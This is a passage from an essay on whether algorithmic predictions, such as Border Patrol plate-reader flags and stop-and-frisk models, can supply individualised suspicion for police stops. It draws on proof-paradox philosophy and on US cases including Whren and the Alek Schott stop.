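Ferguson (2015), in *Big Data and Predictive Reasonable Suspicion*, is more concerned about how much police can now look up. He calls the traditional doctrine "small data" because an officer watching a stranger usually has only a few facts. In his example, face recognition identifies a convicted robber in a neighbourhood where police are investigating robberies. The officer's screen shows his past arrests, his criminal associates and records linking him to pawn shop trades soon after earlier robberies. All of this is specific to the man, though he is doing nothing overtly criminal.

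Ferguson fears that reasonable suspicion could come to justify stops instead of preventing them, because an officer with enough records may find something suspicious about a great many people. But he also thinks the same data could strengthen the standard. For instance, an officer who can find a man's old arrests in seconds could also be expected to check whether he lives or works on the street where he was seen.

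*'Plausible Cause'* (Brennan-Marquez, 2017) argues that the main point of the probable cause standard is to make police explain why the facts suggest wrongdoing, and a judge must find the explanation plausible. The argument applies to *Terry* as well. In the past, this requirement also kept accuracy reasonably high, because an officer with no good explanation was probably guessing. A powerful model, however, could make accurate predictions that nobody can explain.

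Brennan-Marquez thinks a judge would lose something even then, because judges use explanations to check for more than error. Suppose the route model is right about 62% of the drivers it flags, and one of its strongest predictors is a stop at a particular church that helps migrants. A judge might well object that police should not treat churchgoing as grounds for suspicion, but could not raise that objection knowing only the success rate.

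Simmons and Brennan-Marquez are closer than their titles suggest, since both would keep judges from accepting a model they cannot understand. They would probably part ways over a readable model whose patterns make no sense to anyone. Simmons mentions software that predicts fewer aggravated assaults on windy days. A judge could read such a rule and measure its success without having any account of why it works. (Other scholars reject statistical evidence about individuals however accurate it is, which is a separate argument.)

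Joh (2015), in *What Big Data Means for the Fourth Amendment*, notes that Ferguson and Rich both expected police to adopt such programs soon. She warns that the technology might get too far ahead of the law.

### How well officers' own reasons predict

Comparing a model with an officer also requires evidence about the officer. New York has an unusual amount because its police had to record why they stopped people. According to *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024), they made over 100,000 stops a year between 2003 and 2013. Their records include the time and place, reasons such as a suspicious bulge or furtive movements, and whatever the officers found.

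In *Precinct or Prejudice?* (2016), Goel, Rao and Shroff used these records to estimate how likely each person was to have a weapon, given what the officer knew before searching. They chose stops in which the officer suspected illegal possession of a weapon, because the record shows whether police found one. Their model was a logistic regression, like the hypothetical route score, and its inputs included the place, the time and the reasons the officer had reported. They fitted it to earlier stops and tested it on stops from 2011 and 2012.

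In more than 40% of the stops, the estimated chance of finding a weapon was below 1%. Most of the weapons police found were knives. Police recovered most of the weapons in the 6% of stops with the highest estimates. A simple rule using three of the officers' reasons (a suspicious object, a suspicious bulge, and sights or sounds of criminal activity) worked nearly as well as the full model.

The overall success rate was low too. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing machine learning models, includes a version of the same records. Filtering reduces its 621,696 stops for suspected weapon possession to 506,283. Police found an illegal weapon in 3.5% of the remaining stops.

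Goel and his colleagues also found that black and Hispanic people made up a disproportionate share of the stops with low chances of success, for two reasons. Officers stopped people of all races on weaker grounds in high-crime, mostly minority areas, especially around public housing. They also stopped black and Hispanic people on weaker grounds than white people in similar situations.

A 1% chance does not prove that a stop was illegal, because the courts have never set a minimum probability. The officer may also have noticed something that the form had no box for. Officers filled in the form afterwards, so the reasons on it may not be the ones that prompted the stop. Researchers know whether someone had a weapon only if police searched that person, so the 2024 study trained its own 33-input model only on people whom police had frisked. Nobody can tell from these records how many people with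 weapons walked past without being stopped.

Even with these limits, the study is strong evidence that officers can report specific facts that barely support their conclusions. It also suggests that statistics could help officers rather than replace them. The model's most useful inputs were things an officer had seen, such as an object that looked like a weapon, and the statistics helped identify which of those observations deserved weight.

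### Border Patrol flags

Simmons expected police to start citing algorithmic predictions in court before long. But former US Border Patrol officials told Tau and Burke that the agency tried to keep the number-plate readers used for its predictions out of police reports and court documents, and even proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing details about them.

The cameras photograph passing cars, and software converts each plate into text with a location. An algorithm then searches the records and flags unusual "patterns of life", such as a quick trip to the border or a route that seems to avoid a checkpoint. A person inspects the flag, and agents may ask local police to stop the car. Tau and Burke could not find out how the algorithm defines a quick trip or an odd route, so it is unclear how much of the pattern officials wrote and how much, if any, a program learned from past cases.

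In February 2025, a police officer in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, who drove for a company that carries parcels to families in Mexico. The officer said he was driving 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone, but Border Patrol had requested the stop. Police found no contraband but arrested him over several thousand dollars in cash, which his employer said came from customers. Prosecutors brought no charges and eventually dropped their attempt to seize the money and the vehicle. The employer estimates he spent $20,000 on legal fees.

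In 2022, deputies stopped Alek Schott after an overnight trip from Houston to a town about 80 miles from the border, where he had met a colleague before a business meeting. They searched his car, kept him at the roadside for more than an hour and found nothing, and Schott sued. His hotel stay and his meeting were verifiable facts, but they fit a business trip at least as well as a smuggling run.

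Nobody outside the agency knows how often these flags are right. One former agent in California claimed that 85% of stops turned up contraband once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official in another sector knew of no successful stop based only on plate patterns. The deputy who stopped Schott said after the search that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens", which Schott's lawyers take to mean that most searches find nothing. These recollections come from people in different places and could all be accurate, but none is nearly as rigorous as the controlled testing that the Supreme Court relied on in *Harris*.

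The agency also uses financial records. *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* (Cox, 2026) identified Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams in two Border Patrol sectors, one on the Canadian border and one on the Mexican border. In May 2026, a Montana Highway Patrol sergeant stopped Kyle Olson and told him his number plate was partly obstructed. Olson worked on a licensed cannabis farm in California and was taking marijuana products home to Wisconsin. Police charged him with driving under the influence and later with possession with intent to distribute.

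Olson learned about the flag only because his criminal case produced a government document that described it. *The Highway Tip Sheet* (Uncovered Investigates, 2026) quotes the analyst's explanation that Olson's records suggested "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity". This gives a conclusion and a generalisation but no specific fact. A judge could not tell from it whether Olson had withdrawn cash, received a transfer or bought fuel in a certain town. The discovery of marijuana does not supply the missing facts, because under *Terry* courts judge a stop by what the officer knew beforehand.

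Customs and Border Protection, the parent agency, told Tau and Burke that it uses plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, under a "stringent, multi-layered policy framework" and constitutional protections. It defended the financial analysis in similar terms, and said that revealing its methods, data sources or targeting criteria could compromise investigations and endanger agents. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns against such surveillance, points out in *CBP's Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data* (2026) that the agency has also refused to explain how it obtained the financial records.

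The concern about revealing criteria is reasonable, since smugglers could change roads. But *Fox* offers a way to protect sources while still giving a court some facts, and the statement about Olson does not include even those.

Courts have long allowed a driver's route to count towards suspicion. Barrett cites a 1975 Supreme Court decision that lets officers near the border consider their distance from it, the usual traffic on a road and their experience of smuggling there. In *United States v. Arvizu* (2002), a road sensor alerted Border Patrol to a minivan on a remote Arizona route that smugglers used to avoid a checkpoint. The Court upheld the stop, but the agent had also followed the van and could cite the driver's behaviour, the passengers and the time of day. A judge could examine each of these facts and the inference from them.

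American courts do not yet seem to have decided whether a route or financial flag could justify a stop without such observations. They rarely face the question because an officer who sees a traffic offence may stop the car for that and need not defend the flag.

Police1's *Judge rules Okla. deputy's warrantless ALPR search violated Fourth Amendment* (2026) reports that a judge excluded evidence from a case in which an Oklahoma deputy had searched plate-reader records without a warrant. The deputy had begun following a rental car only because it had California plates. The ruling concerns the earlier step of accessing the records, so it does not settle how much suspicion a travel pattern can support. But it casts doubt on Simmons's assumption that police can generate predictions from such data without first meeting any legal threshold.

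## Whether a statistic can justify a judgement about one person

If enough of a model's flags proved correct, police might want to stop a driver because of a flag alone. Philosophers and lawyers have argued for about fifty years over whether a statistic like this can justify a judgement about one person. Ross notes in *Recent Work on the Proof Paradox* that the puzzles behind the argument may look academic at first but matter for practical questions such as DNA evidence. The puzzles concern the support condition, because both sides accept that the figures are true but disagree about whether such figures can justify the conclusion.

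### The rodeo and the bus

Cohen (1977), in *The Probable and the Provable*, imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody can testify whether one spectator, A, paid or climbed over the fence. The probability that he did not pay is 0.501. In a civil lawsuit, the claimant usually has to show only that the claim is more likely true than false, so the organisers should apparently win against A. By the same reasoning, they should win against every other spectator and collect 1,000 admission fees, although 499 people had already paid.

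Cohen thought this absurd. He traced the mistake to the idea that the two sides divide a fixed amount of probability between them, so that any probability one side lacks must belong to the other. He wanted courts to compare the strength of the two cases instead, and the organisers have very little evidence about A in particular.

American judges faced a similar problem in a case from Winthrop, Massachusetts. In 1941, a bus forced Betty Smith's car into a parked one. According to *A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001), she was too busy trying to avoid the accident to see any identifying marks on the bus. She sued Rapid Transit, the only company with a bus line on that street, and lost. The state's highest court accepted that the "mathematical chances" perhaps somewhat favoured her, but held that this was not enough.

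*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two cases with the same 30% risk of a mistake. In the first, an eyewitness who is right about 70% of the time says the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company, and a court would readily believe her. In the second, there is no eyewitness, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area, and a court would typically refuse to find against it.

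### What "80% accurate" could mean

Berman (2020), in *Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data*, applies the puzzle to policing. An officer stops a car that rolled through a traffic light and enters its number plate into her computer. A model "known to be accurate 80 percent of the time" predicts that the car is carrying drugs. The officer needs probable cause to search the boot, and Berman asks whether she now has it.

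To answer, a court would have to know what the 80% measures. It could be the share of smugglers the model flags, the share of all drivers it classifies correctly, or the share of its flags that are right. Only the last measures how likely the officer is to find drugs in this car.

The difference can be enormous when smuggling is rare. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 drivers on a road are smuggling drugs, and the model flags 80 of them. The value of a flag then depends on how many innocent drivers the model also flags:

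| Share of innocent drivers flagged | Innocent drivers flagged | Smugglers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19,980 | 80 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 999 | 80 | 7.4% |
| 0.02% | 20 | 80 | 80% |

A model that flags 80% of smugglers and clears 80% of innocent drivers classifies 80% of all drivers correctly, so its developer could truthfully call it 80% accurate. Yet 996 of every 1,000 drivers it flagged would be innocent. Overall accuracy is a particularly poor guide here because a program that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.9% of drivers.

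Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same results. *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence* (2026) uses its odds form to examine a burglary suspect who fits the profile of earlier offenders. For the drivers it is:

odds after a flag = odds before × (chance of a flag if smuggling ÷ chance of a flag if innocent)

Before any flag, the odds that a driver is smuggling are 1 to 999. If the model flags 80% of smugglers and 20% of innocent drivers, a smuggler is four times as likely to be flagged as an innocent driver. A flag therefore raises the odds to 4 to 999, a probability of about 0.4%. To raise the probability to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, a flag would have to be about 4,000 times as likely for a smuggler as for an innocent driver.

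People often neglect the starting odds, known as the base rate. Berman describes an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who told participants that 85% of a city's cabs were green and 15% blue. A witness who could tell the colours apart 80% of the time said that a blue cab had caused an accident. Participants put the chance that it was blue at 80%, although the correct figure is 41%. Their answers improved when they heard instead that the colours were equally common but green cabs had 85% of the accidents. The arithmetic is the same, but the idea that green cabs had worse drivers gave participants a reason to doubt the witness. A police officer who reads "80% accurate" on a screen could easily make the participants' original mistake.

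### Why a correct 80% might still not be enough

Suppose the model really is right in 80 of every 100 flags. Berman argues that the officer still may not search a car because of a flag alone. Her argument can be set out in five steps:

1. The 80% figure describes the flagged cars as a group. Twenty of every hundred drivers in the group are innocent, and the figure does not identify them.
2. The police therefore have the same evidence against an innocent flagged driver as against a guilty one.
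3. To search someone's car, the police need a reason to choose this person rather than another.
4. A figure that applies equally to everyone in a group does not provide such a reason.
5. Raising the figure to 90% or 99% makes no difference, because it would still apply equally to everyone in the group.

If all five are true, no statistic, however high, can justify a judgement about one person by itself. Berman accepts that a prediction must be reasonably accurate, but denies that accuracy is ever enough.

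The fourth step has some support in American law. According to Berman, police who know that nine in ten men on a street are selling drugs still may not search any one of them without further evidence. She also discusses an example from the legal scholar Jane Bambauer, in which a reliable study finds illegal drugs in 60% of the student rooms at Harvard. Scholars generally place the threshold for probable cause below 50%, yet a judge would refuse a warrant for any particular room. If smoke and the smell of marijuana were coming from under one door, the police would have a reason to search that room instead of the one next to it.

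But a flag distinguishes the driver from nearly everyone else on the road, since the model flagged only 100 of 100,000 cars. The first two steps also apply to eyewitnesses. If witnesses in certain conditions are right 80% of the time, 20 of every 100 people they identify are innocent, and nobody knows which 20. Anyone who would act on the witness's word but not on the model's score has to identify a difference other than probability.

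### What might be missing

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suggests that the difference is a causal connection. In her example, a cab weaves across the road at night and causes a crash, and six in ten of the cabs in town belong to Red Cab. That proportion neither helped cause the crash nor resulted from it. But if a witness says the cab looked red, its being red would explain why it looked that way. Evidence can also concern a cause of the crash. If Red Cab had thrown a party for its drivers that evening and it had turned into a drunken brawl, the party would help explain why one of its cabs was weaving.

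Thomson accepts some statistical evidence. If an employer's workforce differs sharply in racial composition from the local population, for example, an intention to discriminate would explain both the figures and the rejection of a particular applicant. She also accepts that an eyewitness may be less reliable than a statistic, but she argues that a causal connection between the evidence and the fact at issue makes a correct verdict more than luck. She gives the example of a man who holds five of the hundred tickets in a lottery. He is 95% likely to lose, but a friend has no right to tell him "I know you are going to lose", even if he does lose.

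Martin Smith, in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, objects that a court can reasonably believe a lying witness if it has no sign of the lie, even though the colour of the bus then has no causal connection with her testimony. Thomson might reply that the court needs only evidence that the alleged fact *would* explain if it were true. That seems fair, but it makes the requirement easy to meet. For example, smuggling would explain a short night trip to the border, but a visit to a sister would also explain it.

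Enoch and his co-authors propose sensitivity instead. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it if it were false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the eyewitness would probably not have named Blue Bus, so a finding based on her testimony is sensitive. But Blue Bus would still have owned 70% of the buses, so a court relying on that figure would have found against it anyway.

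In Smith's counterexample, 100 people carry televisions out of a shop during a riot, and the till shows that only one of them paid. Police catch one of the 100, Joe, with a television and know nothing else about him. Suppose Joe is a passer-by who saw the looting and joined in. If he had not stolen a television, he would have gone home without one, and there would have been no evidence against him. The evidence is therefore sensitive to his guilt, but Smith thinks it would still be wrong to convict him on it. If Joe is the one customer who paid, the same evidence is not sensitive. A court would therefore have to decide whether Joe was guilty before it could tell whether the evidence was sensitive.

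Enoch and colleagues illustrate their own doubt with a choice between two legal systems for one's children. One convicts people only on evidence that meets the right philosophical standard, while the other convicts fewer innocent people. They would choose the more accurate system, and they call the opposite preference a kind of fetishism. They therefore appeal to incentives to justify courts' distrust of statistics. If courts held spectators liable because of attendance figures, A would lose whether or not he had paid, so the law would give him no reason to pay. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, Enoch and Spectre (2019) later defend their account against counterexamples but remain sceptical that theories of knowledge should settle legal policy.

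In Smith's own proposal, testimony provides what he calls normic support. Evidence gives normic support to a conclusion if, given that evidence, the conclusion being false would require more explanation than it being true. If an eyewitness wrongly says that a Blue Bus vehicle caused the accident, there must be some explanation, for example that she lied, hallucinated or saw the company's logo on someone else's bus. But if the company owns 90% of the buses and the bus in the accident was one of the other 10%, nothing needs explaining.

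Evidence that includes a percentage can still have this kind of support. In *Kaminsky v. Hertz Corp.* (1980), a Michigan court found the rental company Hertz liable for damage caused by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo, after hearing that Hertz owned 90% of such trucks. Scholars often cite the case as a rare example of liability based on statistics alone. Smith argues that the logo itself supported the finding, because a Hertz logo on another company's truck would need an explanation.

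DNA evidence is a harder case for Smith. In a cold hit, police compare a sample from a crime scene with a database and find a match with someone who has no other known link to the crime. Another person might share the profile by chance. However unlikely that is, it would need no special explanation, so Smith's standard would rule out a conviction based on a cold hit alone. American courts have convicted people on little more than that. Smith acknowledges that readers could treat this either as a criticism of those convictions or as a reason to reject his standard. He also acknowledges that he has not shown why the law should care about normic support, and that testimony can give a claim normic support even when the claim is quite improbable because many things could have misled the witness. That is one reason to require a high probability as well.

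Berman borrows Smith's idea and also explains why the law should care. She argues that individual suspicion protects dignity, autonomy and procedural justice. It protects dignity by keeping the state out of people's private lives unless it has a good reason that concerns them in particular. It protects autonomy because people are answerable for what they have done and can always act differently from what a model predicts. Procedural justice requires that the driver be able to learn the reason for the search and contest it. If the police rely only on the 80% figure, they can tell an innocent driver only that she must be in the other 20%.

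However, these values do not clearly favour officers over models. Berman herself notes that courts accept vague grounds such as "furtive movements", and that some officers justify searches afterwards with stock phrases. An innocent person searched on an officer's weak hunch loses as much privacy as one selected by a model, and may get no better explanation. If using a model would spare hundreds of innocent people a search, their dignity also counts.

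### The case for using the statistic

Frederick Schauer, a legal scholar, doubts that statistical judgements lack anything that individual judgements have. His book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*, as Berman summarises it, starts with a town that bans pit bulls. Owners of gentle pit bulls complain that the town should judge each dog individually, perhaps by banning only dogs that have bitten someone. Schauer replies that "dogs that have bitten someone" is also a generalisation. One of those dogs may have been defending its owner, and a dog that has never bitten anyone may do so tomorrow. More detail makes the group smaller, but the decision still depends on what is usually true of its members.

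The same reasoning applies to evidence that seems to be about one person. *What It Means to Respect Individuality* (Liu and Liang, 2020) gives the example of someone who calls another person "sweetie". The word suggests that they are in a relationship, but only because people who use it usually are. The paper quotes Schauer's view that an apparently individual analysis is "simply an aggregate of stereotypes". A court that believes an eyewitness likewise relies on how often such witnesses are right.

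Schauer also points to what generalisations can achieve. Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* reports that pit bulls accounted for 20 of 28 recorded deaths from dog bites but only 1% of American dogs. Taken at face value, those figures make a pit bull roughly 250 times as likely to kill someone as another dog. (They do not make any particular pit bull likely to kill someone, because such deaths are very rare.)

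For police stops, the argument concerns the innocent people who are searched. Suppose officers using their own judgement find drugs in 10% of the cars they search. To catch 80 smugglers, they have to search 800 cars, 720 of them belonging to innocent drivers. With a model that is right in 80% of its flags, they would catch the same number by searching 100 cars, only 20 of them belonging to innocent drivers. Anyone who rejects the model has to justify searching the other 700 innocent drivers. Appeals to dignity seem a rather weak justification, particularly as courts already accept DNA matches. Krauss (2022), in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, goes further and defends statistical evidence as sufficient for a conviction or a finding of liability.

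Schauer (2021), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification*, also objects to the rodeo example. Courts start with a particular wrongful act and ask whether the defendant committed it. There were 501 separate fraudulent entries, and the chance that A made any particular one is only one in 1,000. Similarly, a court could not convict a man who admits to one of ten recent burglaries but refuses to say which. This objection is less convincing if the organisers can define the act as A's own entry, whenever it happened, because the chance that he did not pay is still 0.501. Schauer also accepts that the objection does not apply to the bus example, since the accident is specific and only the owner of the bus is unknown. Nor does it apply to Berman's car, where the question is whether there are drugs in one particular boot.

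Berman replies to the wider argument that generalisations differ in kind. A ban on pit bulls depends on a dog's breed, whereas a ban on dogs that have bitten someone depends on what the dog has done. *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence* also defends a distinction between profiling and evidence specific to the case, against the objection that legal reasoning uses generalisations everywhere. These replies show that Schauer has not shown all generalisations to be equally acceptable, but they do not resolve the case of the 700 drivers.

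But the comparison favours the model only under two assumptions. First, 80% of the model's flags have to be right, which is far harder to achieve than 80% accuracy in general. If only about 0.4% of flags are right, the police would search 19,980 innocent drivers to catch the same 80 smugglers. Second, the model's searches have to replace the officers' searches. If the police carry out both, they search 20 more innocent people instead of 700 fewer. Schauer's case is strong when both conditions hold, and a police force that wants to rely on it should have to show that they do.

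### Which group to count

Any statistic about a person comes from a group she belongs to, called a reference class, and everyone belongs to many. In the hypothetical driver's case, one in 200 cars making the same trip carried contraband. The rate might be one in 5,000 among cars owned by nurses at the hospital in the border town, and one in 20 among cars that stop at a petrol station known for drug sales. All three figures could be correct, and the driver could belong to all three groups.

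If we always choose the narrowest group, we run out of data. The legal scholars Michael Pardo and Ronald Allen, whom Berman quotes, point out that ever more detailed classes eventually lead to "the event itself". Only one car made exactly this trip on this night with this driver. Its rate is either 0% or 100%, and the police are trying to find out which.

A machine learning model has the same problem even when it uses many inputs. Thirty yes-or-no inputs allow more than a billion combinations, so most combinations will never appear in the records. The model has to estimate the driver's risk from cars that differ from hers in some respects, and its design and training determine how much each difference affects the estimate. Two models with the same overall accuracy can therefore give her different risk estimates. Berman cites a comparison of 500,000 credit files, in which 29% of consumers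 had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three American credit bureaus.

Eyewitnesses raise the same difficulty, as Enoch and colleagues acknowledge when they set it aside. A witness may be right 70% of the time in general but less often at night or without her glasses, so the need to choose a group does not distinguish statistics from testimony. But it means that "the probability that this driver is smuggling" has no single value for the model to estimate. A court that hears a figure of 80% should ask which drivers the developer counted, and whether the figure also holds for groups such as the nurses.

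### What this means for a model's score

On Thomson's account, whether a score is individualised evidence depends largely on its inputs. If the driver was smuggling, that would explain her short trip to the border but not her place of birth, so only the trip is individualised evidence, though weak. A score that combines the two is partly individualised, but ordinary training does not separate the inputs that smuggling would explain from those that are only correlated with it.

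Whether the score is sensitive depends on what she would have done if she had not been smuggling. The model would not have flagged her if she had stayed at home, but it would have flagged her anyway if she had driven the same road to visit her sister. As in the case of Joe's television, a judge who does not know why she made the trip cannot tell which she would have done.

The score does worse under Smith's standard, because a wrong flag needs no explanation when the model is known to be wrong one time in five, or even one time in a hundred. Software that examined an X-ray scan of her car and reported a hidden package might come closer to meeting the standard, since a mistake could call for an explanation, such as a faulty scanner.

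Berman would not allow a search based on the route score alone, however accurate it was. She treats radar guns, DNA tests and drug-sniffing dogs differently because they answer questions of fact, while a predictive model determines whether many factors add up to suspicion. That distinction is less clear than it looks, because the model in her own example also predicts a fact, namely whether a car contains drugs. Thomson's causal test is a better way to draw it, because the drugs cause the smell a dog responds to.

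Schauer's approach could allow the score if the police can show how often its flags are correct among the drivers they actually screen. A court could then weigh that rate against the harm of searching innocent people.

A developer might try to satisfy the critics by using only the driver's own conduct as input, leaving out her age, address and place of birth. This would meet part of Berman's objection, since the police would no longer act against the driver because of what she is. It could also improve incentives if people could avoid a flag by doing nothing wrong. But the figures against Joe and A also depend on their own conduct. Joe carried the television out of the shop and A chose to attend the rodeo, but the innocent people in each group did the same thing.

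The objection therefore applies less to a score based on conduct that innocent people rarely engage in. Footage of Joe climbing out through a broken window would be much stronger evidence than the television in his arms, because a paying customer would normally use the door. Similarly, a recording of the driver taking a package from a hidden compartment would add far more to the case against her than another night on the back road. But an officer with that recording could tell a judge what it shows without mentioning the score.

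## Deciding because of the facts, not merely in line with them

Suppose the police do have a recording of the driver taking a package from a hidden compartment, but nobody has watched the recording when the patrol pulls her over because of her route score. As with the detective's unread note, the police have good grounds for the stop but do not act on them.

Philosophers distinguish between having good grounds for a belief and holding the belief on those grounds. They call the link between a belief and its grounds the basing relation. The basis condition applies the same idea to decisions.

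### Lehrer's lawyer

Keith Lehrer (1971), in *How Reasons Give Us Knowledge*, imagines a lawyer defending a man charged with eight murders. The evidence that the man committed seven of them is conclusive, and everyone assumes he committed the eighth. The lawyer believes in tarot cards, and a reading convinces him that his client is innocent of the eighth murder. He then re-examines the evidence and works out a complicated argument that proves it. He can see that the argument is sound, but the crime was so horrifying that only his faith in the cards keeps him convinced.

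Lehrer thought that the lawyer knows his client is innocent because he has a sound argument and understands it. Philosophers who favour a causal account disagree, because they think a belief rests on evidence only if the evidence produces or sustains it. If the cards had come out differently, the lawyer would have thought his client guilty, even with the same argument.

A fact can cause a decision without supporting it, so a causal connection alone is not enough. In an example from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, someone is so startled to see a friend that he spills hot tea on his leg, and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing the friend caused the belief but is no evidence for it. Similarly, a model could raise the driver's score just because her file contained an attachment, whatever the attachment said. A detective's note in the file would then have caused the flag without being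 a reason for it.

On Marshall Swain's counterfactual account, a belief can also rest on evidence that did not cause it, provided the evidence would have caused it if the actual cause had been absent. For example, a calmer lawyer might believe his client is innocent because of the cards, though the argument would have convinced him without them. His belief rests only on the cards on a strictly causal account, but on Swain's it also rests on the argument.

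The difference matters for a model with several inputs. Suppose the three-variable route formula gains a fourth variable, with a weight of 5, for a detective's note that the driver bought illegal pills. The threshold is still 0.5:

| Inputs present | z | Score | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night trip and note | 5.5 | 0.996 | Yes |
| Night trip only | 0.5 | 0.62 | Yes |
| Note only | 1 | 0.73 | Yes |
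| Neither | −4 | 0.02 | No |

If an examiner deletes only the note or only the trip and runs the formula again, the flag stays. The examiner might conclude that neither mattered, but a car with neither scores only 0.02. The note raised the score and would have been enough without the trip, but the police would have stopped the driver even without the note. Whether the flag rests on the note depends on which of these facts a court considers decisive.

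### When a court looks at motives

American courts have no single answer, and for traffic stops they mostly ignore the officer's reasons. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), plain-clothes drug officers in Washington became suspicious of a truck that waited more than 20 seconds at a stop sign. When it turned without signalling and sped off, they stopped it and saw bags of crack cocaine in a passenger's hands. The defendants argued that the traffic offence was an excuse, and that police rules discouraged plain-clothes officers from making such stops.

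The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the stop because the officers had probable cause to believe that the driver had broken traffic law. It held that an officer's subjective intentions "play no role" in ordinary probable-cause analysis. It added that a driver who alleges that police stopped them because of their race can still rely on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, where motives matter.

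Employment law takes a different approach. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), a newspaper company dismissed a 62-year-old employee, who sued for age discrimination. The company then discovered that she had copied confidential documents and argued that it would have dismissed her for that. The Supreme Court ruled that the copying could reduce what she recovered but could not defeat her claim, because the company could not have dismissed her for something it did not know about. The unopened recording would fail as a justification for the same reason. American lenders likewise must give their actual reasons for refusing credit.

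The Supreme Court applied a counterfactual test in *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977). A school board had declined to rehire a teacher, partly because he had told a radio station about a staff dress code and partly because he had made obscene gestures at pupils. The call to the station may have been constitutionally protected, but the Court held that the board could still win if it proved that it would have made the same decision without the call.

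Washington State's highest court combined the two approaches in *State v. Arreola* (2012). The state's constitution, unlike the federal one, forbids pretext stops, in which an officer uses a minor offence as cover for investigating something else. An officer followed a car after a report of drunk driving, saw no sign of it and stopped the car for an altered exhaust, though he still mainly wanted to check whether the driver was drunk. The court upheld the stop because the exhaust was an "actual, conscious, and independent cause" of it, and the officer would have stopped the car for that alone.

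Courts applying these approaches to the route model would need very different evidence. Under *Whren*, a judge would never need to examine the model, because the police could use any score to choose a driver as long as an officer then had an independent legal ground for stopping her. Under the *Arreola* test, the officer would have to show that this ground itself led him to make the stop. If the note was an input to the model, someone would also have to show how it affected the score. A court following *Mt. Healthy* could run the model again without a forbidden input, which is impossible with a school board's decision. But this would show only whether the flag changed, not whether the patrol would have stopped the driver without a flag.

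A good argument for *Whren* is that motives are hard to prove, and a guilty driver seems to have little claim to go free because an officer caught her for the wrong reason. The rule also protects people reasonably well when the required facts are rare. Few drivers have a detective's note in their file, so a police force that needs one before each stop cannot stop many people, whatever its motives.

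The rule protects people much less when the facts it requires are true of almost everyone. Few drivers make a long trip without drifting, speeding slightly or signalling late, so the police can choose whom to stop by travel pattern and then wait for an offence. The Institute for Justice's *Texas Sheriff's Deputy Falsifies Traffic Offense to Justify Unwarranted Truck Search* cites state data showing that Texas police made about 7.2 million traffic stops in 2022, some 94% of them for alleged traffic violations. These figures don't show how many stops were pretexts, but they suggest that officers can easily find a lawful ground for one.

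### The stop of Alek Schott

Alek Schott, whom Texas deputies stopped after his overnight business trip, could challenge even the traffic offence. Deputy Joel Babb pulled him over near San Antonio at 11:15 a.m. and accused him of "drifting over that fog line pretty hard", referring to the painted line at the edge of the road. Schott had a dashboard camera, and the Institute for Justice's *Original Complaint for Declaratory, Injunctive, and Retrospective Relief* (2023), filed on his behalf, states that he never crossed the line while Babb could see him.

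The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) article *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over* (Stanley, 2026) reports that the deputy later admitted the accusation was false. Babb had also been in a group chat with federal agents. According to Tau and Burke, he deleted it from his phone, but Schott's lawyers recovered some of the messages. In a deposition, Babb said of the state traffic code that "there's thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for".

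It is less clear how Schott's trip first attracted attention. Tau and Burke describe a tip from Border Patrol agents, while Stanley attributes the tip to a federal fusion centre, an office where agencies share intelligence. Reason's *Cops used AI surveillance to detain an innocent Texas driver* (2026) credits AI-powered number-plate readers. Tau and Burke do not establish whether an algorithm or an agent picked out the trip.

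The search had a separate problem. Schott refused to let Babb search his truck, so Babb called for a drug dog, which jumped up at the truck. Under *Florida v. Harris*, a certified dog's alert can normally justify a search. But Schott's lawyers say the handler's body camera recorded him gesture upwards and say something a split second before the dog jumped. If the dog was responding to its handler, the alert was not evidence of drugs, however well the dog had done in tests.

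The Institute for Justice announced in *Federal Jury Strikes Down Texas Sheriff’s Surveillance-Driven Traffic Stop Program* (2026) that a federal jury had found Bexar County liable on 28 September 2026. Putman writes in *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* (2026) that the verdict centred on evidence that the traffic violation had not occurred and that the stop resulted from a county policy or custom. The policy or custom mattered because American law does not make a county liable merely for employing an officer who broke the rules.

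So the verdict does not establish a rule against police choosing drivers by their travel patterns. If Schott had drifted over the line, the initial stop would have been lawful under *Whren*. The deputy would still have needed reasonable suspicion to prolong the stop for a dog sniff, under the Supreme Court's decision in *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015). Babb said that Schott was nervous and gave few details of his trip, but Schott's lawyers say the video shows him calm and direct.

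Schott also needed his own dashcam recording, since a driver without one might have had only his word against the deputy's. More than three months after the stop, he was still asking a county employee for patrol-car video that showed a reason to pull him over, according to an email in an exhibit to *Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment on Liability* (2025). He noted in the email that she had not watched any video when they last spoke.

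### A lead without known facts

An immigration officer in Oregon knew less about the lead he followed than Babb, who at least knew that the tip concerned a travel pattern. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes the officer's testimony about ELITE, software that Palantir developed for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). ELITE combines government and commercial data, maps possible deportation targets and gives each address a confidence score. The officer compared it to Google Maps and testified that an ELITE lead had prompted the raid under review, but he did not know what data the system's recommendations were based on.

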